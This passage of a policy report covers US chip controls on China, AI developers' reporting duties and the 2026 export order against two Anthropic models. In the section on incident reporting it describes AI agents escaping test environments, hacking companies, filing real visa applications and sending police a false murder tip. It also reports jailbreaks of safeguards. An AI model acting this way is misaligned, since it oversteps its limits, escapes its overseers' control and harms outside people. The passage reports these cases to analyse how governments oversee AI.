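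Z.AI's model was already late because American companies had also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rules contributed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months and lists both causes.

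### Running and training models on Huawei chips

Chinese developers can replace some American chips with domestic ones. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to running more of their finished models on Chinese chips, and that Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei's. Each Huawei chip used to answer users' questions can free an American one for training.

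Training on Chinese chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented. It predicted that developers would still prefer Western chips for training when they could get them, but could train on Chinese chips at extra cost. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's systems. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can already support a very large training run, though that does not show how its cost or speed compares with Nvidia's.

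### What Chinese army purchasing records show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchasing notices to attract bids from commercial companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to select and translate the notices, then read a large subset themselves. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

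Some notices ask for specific American chips. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling, McFaul and Bresnick report. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from a corporate intelligence company, covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025. More than 540 name a chip model:

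| Nvidia chip | Records | Status for China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Legal until October 2023 |

The title of WireScreen's announcement overstates what the records show. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records do not indicate whether controlled chips reached the military. Some of the A100 requests may predate the restrictions. Records of completed purchases are stronger evidence, and AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes one from October 2026.

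WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, the most direct sign in these records that the controls caused trouble for the military. A researcher could measure this better by checking whether tenders for restricted chips failed more often after each new rule, compared with tenders for similar equipment that remained legal. A count of requests alone cannot show whether the controls worked, because many requests could mean either that the military gets the chips easily or that it keeps asking because it cannot get them.

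Nvidia calls the idea that China's military relies on a small number of its chips "silly", according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. The company points out that some notices ask for Huawei chips. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many notices require domestic technology and that they cannot assess how widely the PLA uses American chips. But at least for research, the requests for H100s contradict Jensen Huang's claim that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. In November 2026, a congressional commission concluded that China's military was still seeking Nvidia chips while Chinese processors lagged, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

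Limits on China's total supply are unlikely to stop orders for sixteen chips, but they could affect the army more through the models it uses. McFaul and Bresnick found notices for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and others for cyber training and psychological operations. They argue that slowing China's civilian developers will therefore slow its military too. This is plausible for hacking, where a better model may find flaws that an older one misses, but less convincing for translating documents, which a model several months behind the frontier can do well.

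Two House committees reported similar notices in November 2026 but did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees' report and McFaul and Bresnick's quote the same two phrases from a notice for a cyber training range, so they may be describing the same project. This would be hard for outsiders to check, because Probasco and colleagues do not cite notices individually and say the ones in their study are no longer online.

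### Costs to suppliers and the Chinese response

Nvidia's accounts give some idea of what the controls cost American suppliers. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, after the government restricted the H20 chip, Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion and it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Its revenue from data-center computing fell by only 1 percent, to $33.8 billion, so sales of its other chips must have grown by about $3.7 billion.

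The control may still have cost Nvidia a meaningful amount, because without it the company might have made both sets of sales. But Nvidia could sell some of the affected chips outside China, including about $650 million worth of H20s. As with the Allen panel's 1987 estimate, the lost sales therefore overstate the loss. A good study would compare suppliers that depended heavily on China with similar ones that did not, before and after each rule. It would also have to separate the effects of American restrictions from those of Chinese ones, since by 2026 Beijing was holding back imports of the H200.

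A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese companies had largely overcome the American curbs. Huawei's output has grown quickly, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the shortage that followed. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

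### Bought time or a faster rival

People who think the controls bought time point to this shortage. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would have given China more AI computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold. This seems to be a mistake, since on Epoch's figures such an increase would take Huawei to nearly four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The Institute for Progress argues that selling chips to China would add to its supply and do little to slow its domestic chip industry.

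Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy and improve domestic chips that they would otherwise have ignored. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and support training, and suggests this could eventually put China at the center of AI development. There is some precedent in satellites, where American restrictions encouraged European manufacturers to design products without American parts. But those manufacturers, unlike Huawei, already had comparable technology. Hugging Face also notes that China had been working on its own chips for years before the AI boom, so the controls cannot explain the whole effort.

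Both sides could be right over different periods, with China losing several years of computing power and gaining a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Some observations would help to separate their claims:

- **Huawei's output after the foreign stockpile runs out.** If it stalls in 2027 and 2028, the controls on memory and tools are working. If it keeps doubling on Chinese parts, the critics have a much stronger case.
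- **What Chinese developers buy when they have a choice.** If they pick Huawei chips over legal Nvidia ones at similar prices, American suppliers may have lost them for good. Beijing's import limits currently hide their preferences.
- **Huawei's sales abroad.** A real rival should eventually win customers in countries where Nvidia can also sell.
- **Release dates after the rental rule.** If developers that rented chips slow down much more than those with their own, access to American chips was making a large difference.

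None of these would show how China would have developed without any controls. Researchers cannot estimate that by extending the trend from before 2022, because demand for AI chips rose sharply soon afterward and would have drawn money into Chinese chipmaking anyway. They also have no good comparison country. No other country had leading AI developers, a large chip industry and a government determined to replace imports all at once, and the countries that came closest in one respect could still buy Nvidia's chips.

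## 2023 to 2026: what AI developers report to governments about their models

Chip controls can limit how much computing power a developer has, but officials who want to know what a finished model can do have to ask the developer. The US government first required developers to report this information in October 2023 and dropped the requirement less than fifteen months later. By December 2026, the main binding reporting requirements came from California and the European Union. Developers still largely chose what to tell the US government, although the White House had begun to call incident reports compulsory.

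### The reporting duty of October 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to collect information on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

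Developers can't be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used training compute as a proxy for capability. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

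Developers had to give the government information on:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and what the developer had done in response;
- anything else about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

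Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, the basis of BIS's compulsory industrial surveys. BIS argued that arms manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, satellites and security software, so the government needed to know which models were available, reliable and hard to sabotage. It also wanted to prepare the defense industry for enemies who used the models to develop weapons. This is a reasonable argument for asking about security and reliability, but critics could still object that Biden was stretching a law about military supply. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, traced the order to much broader worries, such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs.

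On January 26, 2024, BIS sent its first mandatory survey, which it later called a pilot, to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that developers would begin giving the government their safety test results. The Defense Production Act generally forbids publishing the survey answers, so outsiders cannot judge how candid or useful they were.

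### The BIS proposal of September 2024

BIS then proposed to make the reports regular. Under the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

1. training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
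2. acquiring or building a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the limit, running at full speed, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the training threshold. About 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the cluster limit, counting 8-bit operations. The November 2026 rule on rented computing has a much lower threshold, about 760 H100s, because BIS wrote it to deny computing to Chinese companies and not just to learn who had it.

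After receiving the email, BIS would have sent the company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to resubmit any incomplete answers, and seven days to respond to any requests for clarification. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing to BIS.

Under the proposal, a developer planning to start a large training run in September would have had to tell BIS by April 15, months before the run began. Officials might have learned much later what the model could do, because the developer did not have to wait for BIS before releasing it. A developer that finished its tests shortly after one quarterly deadline could have released the model before the next.

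The questions also differed from those on an export license application because the required topics did not include who the developer's customers were or what they used the model for. BIS could have asked about these under the last, general topic. The proposal included the export rules' definition of "knowledge", but the word appeared nowhere else in the new section.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies, a small burden for businesses that spend billions on computing. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the officials in charge presented the rule as a way to identify new capabilities at the frontier of AI research. BIS had failed to do this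 with its 2018 call for comments on emerging technologies. Asking 15 companies specific questions in confidence would probably have worked much better.

### Objections to compute thresholds

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, and officials can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the training run. Judging how dangerous a given amount of compute makes a model is much harder. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability.

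DeepSeek's V3 model is a good example. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about 3 percent of the threshold, yet V3 was among the best open-weight models when it was released. Developers can also improve a model's capabilities by distilling a stronger model or letting the model compute for longer before it answers, and neither has to add much to the total training compute.

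*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds, but only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. This seems right for a reporting duty, because missing one of those models is a bigger problem than requiring some paperwork for a harmless one. BIS was supposed to update the thresholds, but its experience with supercomputers in the 1990s suggests it would have had trouble keeping up.

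### Revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. BIS never finalized its proposal, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists it as proposed. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could probably order similar surveys. But the government had run only one compulsory survey, and it could no longer expect regular reports on unreleased models, which were becoming much more capable.

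### What the law requires in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

| Law | What developers report | To whom | How fast | Military or foreign use |
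|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk; no duty to list foreign customers |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to list either kind of customer |
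| EU AI Act | Models that reach the threshold for "systemic risk"; serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Two weeks for models; incidents without undue delay | Systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes are exempt |

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice agreed to report incidents within deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. They also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks.

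Most of these incident duties apply only after something has gone badly wrong. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would not have to file an incident report if it found that its model was very good at designing missiles. It might describe this ability in the safety report it must publish when it releases a model, but a public report is poorly suited to militarily sensitive details.

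SB 53's quarterly summaries come closest to what BIS wanted in 2024, because they cover models the developer uses internally before release. But developers send them to a state emergency agency that has no role in export licensing. California is still working out how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

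Federal officials may eventually replace the state rules. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. In June 2026 members of the House introduced a bill that, unlike the incident laws, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities even if no one has been hurt (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

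### Visa applications and a false murder tip

The White House began demanding incident reports after AI agents repeatedly broke out of test environments. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure systems and hacked into companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

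On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

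The next day the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders did not say what would happen to a company that stayed silent. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. A company that ignored the demand could damage its relations with the government, which may matter a great deal if it wants federal contracts, but it is hard to see which law it would break.

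The task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building the reporting system. The task force has 120 days from October 15 to decide how the government should handle the technology, and it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, citing a White House account of the meeting). Michael's role could bring reports to people who understand military uses, whom the state laws do not reach.

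Three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), published voluntary practices for such cases on October 16. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) thinks the visa applications look much like control incidents. They would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident under SB 53, since they injured nobody. The practices also cover near misses and include keeping tamper-resistant logs and investigating the root cause. If companies send such reports, officials would learn much more from them than from reports of the rare disasters that the state laws cover.

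In the Philadelphia case, the model sent its tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the company contacted the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic noticed. Such a deadline gives a company more time if it monitors its models badly, much as a careless exporter has less to report under the EU's catch-all rule.

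Hoefer also notes that a candid report could help a prosecutor or plaintiff show what a company knew and when. In November the task force apparently accepted this concern. It advised agencies to limit regulatory penalties for cybersecurity incidents for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report more, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese report that relies on an unnamed official. BIS has long offered lower penalties for self-disclosure, but it can punish companies that hide violations, whereas the task force offered leniency before it had a clear penalty for companies that did not report.

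### Testing by agreement

Developers have given officials much of their most useful information voluntarily, by letting government experts test models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release. That fall, the institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, which a developer might not have volunteered. But the agreements did not cover every leading company or require the government to publish its results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

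Nuclear weapons are a special case because most of what a tester needs to know is secret. Since 2024, experts from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, have tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. They gave the company a list of warning signs that it could use without seeing the secrets behind them. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which in early tests separated worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones with about 96 percent accuracy. The company and the government thus found a way to combine what they knew, whereas in the supergun case nobody connected the companies' measurements with what officials knew about Iraq's plans.

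In the spring of 2026, Anthropic briefed US officials in advance on the cyber abilities of its Mythos models, which were exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The briefing let officials start preparing before attackers had similar tools. But the company chooses what to present in a briefing, so officials need their own tests to find out what the company missed.

In June, Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review that would give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The NSA and other agencies were to develop a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models the review would cover. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review would leave gaps if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or 30 days was too short. It compared the order's treatment of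 AI to the Wassenaar controls on dual-use goods such as lasers. It also noted that the government had gone much further when it required Anthropic to suspend access to one model.

The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. It is harder to justify hiding the basic rules, such as which agencies see the results and what they may do with them.

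The American testing institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. As of November, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Such reporting might help senior officials act faster on a dangerous result. But a developer may share less if it fears that its test results will be used in a political dispute, and the public has less reason to trust a favorable result.

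### Reports of foreign misuse

Developers that run their models as online services can see some of what foreign users do with them. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the models for routine work such as translation, research and fixing code.

Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that in September 2025 it had detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. It judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers had told Claude that they were a security firm testing its clients' defenses, which was in effect a false end-use statement. Anthropic closed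 the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities before it published anything.

Such reports are valuable because they reveal information that no export license would have. They are also selective, and a developer may benefit from appearing both vigilant and technically impressive. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published few technical details that others could use to check its account. The biggest gap is in open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers without the developer seeing how they are used.

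### What developers do not know or understate

A developer may also know very little about how its own government uses a model. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

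In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web. This is plausible, because a supplier would not normally see what officers do on a classified military system, especially when another company has built the model into its own product. A reporting duty on Anthropic therefore could not have answered the question. Only the Pentagon and perhaps Palantir had the records, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

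A developer has less excuse for misjudging its own research. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. Using internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

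Officials who had relied on the August report would have expected more time to prepare for the next models than they were likely to get. This matters even if Anthropic misled no one. Acceleration is difficult to measure, and a company can easily be slow to recognize it. The correction came from METR, an outside group to which Anthropic had voluntarily given access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. A government reviewer bound to secrecy could read such evidence without publishing it.

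On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. As with Nvidia's 2022 disclosure of its export letter, a filing for investors gave the public important information about a security matter. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models.

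## 2025 to 2026: export controls on AI models themselves

The United States has twice tried to restrict foreign access to AI models. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the most powerful closed models on its control list, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting foreigners use its two newest models, and withdrew the order 18 days later.

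### The control on model weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes.

BIS first controlled model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's late attempt to limit AI chip exports worldwide. The rule created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the same threshold Biden had used for his reporting requirement. Companies needed a license to send these weights abroad unless an exception applied.

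The entry also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. National Law Review quotes a provision that extended American rules to foreign-made weights if the plant that produced them, or a major component of it, was a controlled item such as an advanced AI chip. A model trained in Malaysia on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed an American license to leave Malaysia. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, BIS also gave American cloud companies a new warning sign concerning customers that were American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Such a customer could train an advanced model in the United States and then pass the weights to its parent.

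Open-weight models were exempt, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. This was consistent with American export law, which generally doesn't restrict published technology and software. The exemption also made practical sense, because a license requirement can't stop a foreign army from using a file that anyone can download.

BIS extended this reasoning to closed models. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a Chinese developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported the weights of any closed model trained with fewer. The exclusion was in effect an automatic test of foreign availability, and it would have spared companies the difficult claims procedure of the 1980s.

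The test had two weaknesses. Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, so a published model could be trained with a great deal of compute and still be much worse than the closed models its publication freed from control. The test also required knowing how much compute the published model had used, which its developer might not disclose or might exaggerate. Companies could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. They could also file a classification request.

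Because published weights were exempt, a developer that could not get a license to send its weights to one foreign partner could apparently have published them for everyone instead. This would probably have been rare, since few companies would give away a model that cost billions to develop.

BIS gave up on enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the rule's entry for model weights formally remained in place for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster lists the entry among the provisions that BIS removed on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. That rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced", so there is no record of licenses, refusals or violations from which to judge whether a control on weights would work.

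### The letter of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a license for any export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately, applied until further notice and covered deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties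 for noncompliance but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

The order covered allies as well as adversaries. It also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including American customers, and by about 10 p.m. on June 12 the public had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic said that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do this to comply. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

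Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because it applied export controls both to models and to providing access to them. BIS had used the same kind of letter to stop Nvidia's chip sales in 2022, but Nvidia knew which of its customers were in China and could keep selling to the rest.

### What the government knew beforehand

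The order came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Officials and Anthropic disagree about almost every other important point, including what the government knew before the release.

Anthropic said that it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the release, together with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations. At the launch, it had said publicly that no developer could make safeguards perfect. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release date several times and that the government had not objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Two days later,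 Axios reported that Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to release Fable 5. Neither side has published the messages that would show whether the government approved the release or only did not object.

In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that Anthropic knew someone might get around the model's safeguards and released it anyway. He did not claim that the company had hidden the risk. Officials also said that Anthropic had failed to honor Trump's recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had told the company that this release would be the first test of that order. But the order's review was voluntary, so it is unclear what Anthropic had failed to do.

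The accounts of June 12 itself conflict too:

| Question | Officials | Anthropic or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the government ask for? | A fix, a pause or a withdrawal | Removal of both models within 90 minutes |
| Did it explain the danger? | It raised specific concerns, which the company brushed off | The first call gave no details |
| Did the company refuse? | Yes | No, it never refused to fix a problem |
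| How serious was the weakness? | A threat to national security | Minor, and it gave users nothing they could not get from other public models |

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's account. He said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the control reluctantly after he refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). The government's and Anthropic's accounts may partly describe the same conversation. A company told to withdraw its main product within 90 minutes, for a reason it thinks is mistaken, may refuse to withdraw it without refusing to fix the problem.

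Officials were also concerned about foreign access to Mythos. About two weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organization had access to the model. The White House said the organization had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic described it as a global telecom company and said Anthropic had revoked the company's access without needing to be threatened. If the White House was right, this was a much more conventional export control problem than the weakness in Fable 5, because it concerned one identifiable customer. A license requirement for Mythos alone would have addressed it.

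An official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. That is a sensible reason for a delay, but it applies equally to American and foreign users. If Anthropic had been able to tell them apart, an export control would have been a strange choice, because it would have blocked only the foreign users.

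### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic's main argument was a version of foreign availability. On June 30 it reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. If so, cutting off Fable 5 denied foreign hackers very little they could not get elsewhere.

The company ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, also read the report, although she got it from Anthropic, and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Officials published no technical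 evidence against the company's conclusion. They may have feared that a weakness they had just heard about would lead to worse ones, which is harder to test than whether one reported result was dangerous.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked when officials had first raised their concerns with the company, whether they had tested other models to the same standard, and what would persuade them to lift the requirement. It also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.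 In such a review, Commerce would have had to explain its reasons to other departments before it acted.

### The terms for lifting the order

Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list was much easier to apply than the original order because Anthropic had to check only whether a customer was on it, not each user's nationality.

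On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, writing to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). DW, citing Reuters, reports that he acted after the company agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, but its wider group of foreign Mythos 5 partners had to wait longer.

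Anthropic described its commitments as follows:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, designated officials get early access to both the model and its safeguards, so that they can run their own tests before a broad release.
- The company notifies the government of significant weaknesses and patterns of misuse, and shares the safeguards it builds in response.
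- It sends officials its reports on hackers and other threats before publishing them.
- It provides staff and computing power for government testing and joint research.
- It works with officials and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard.

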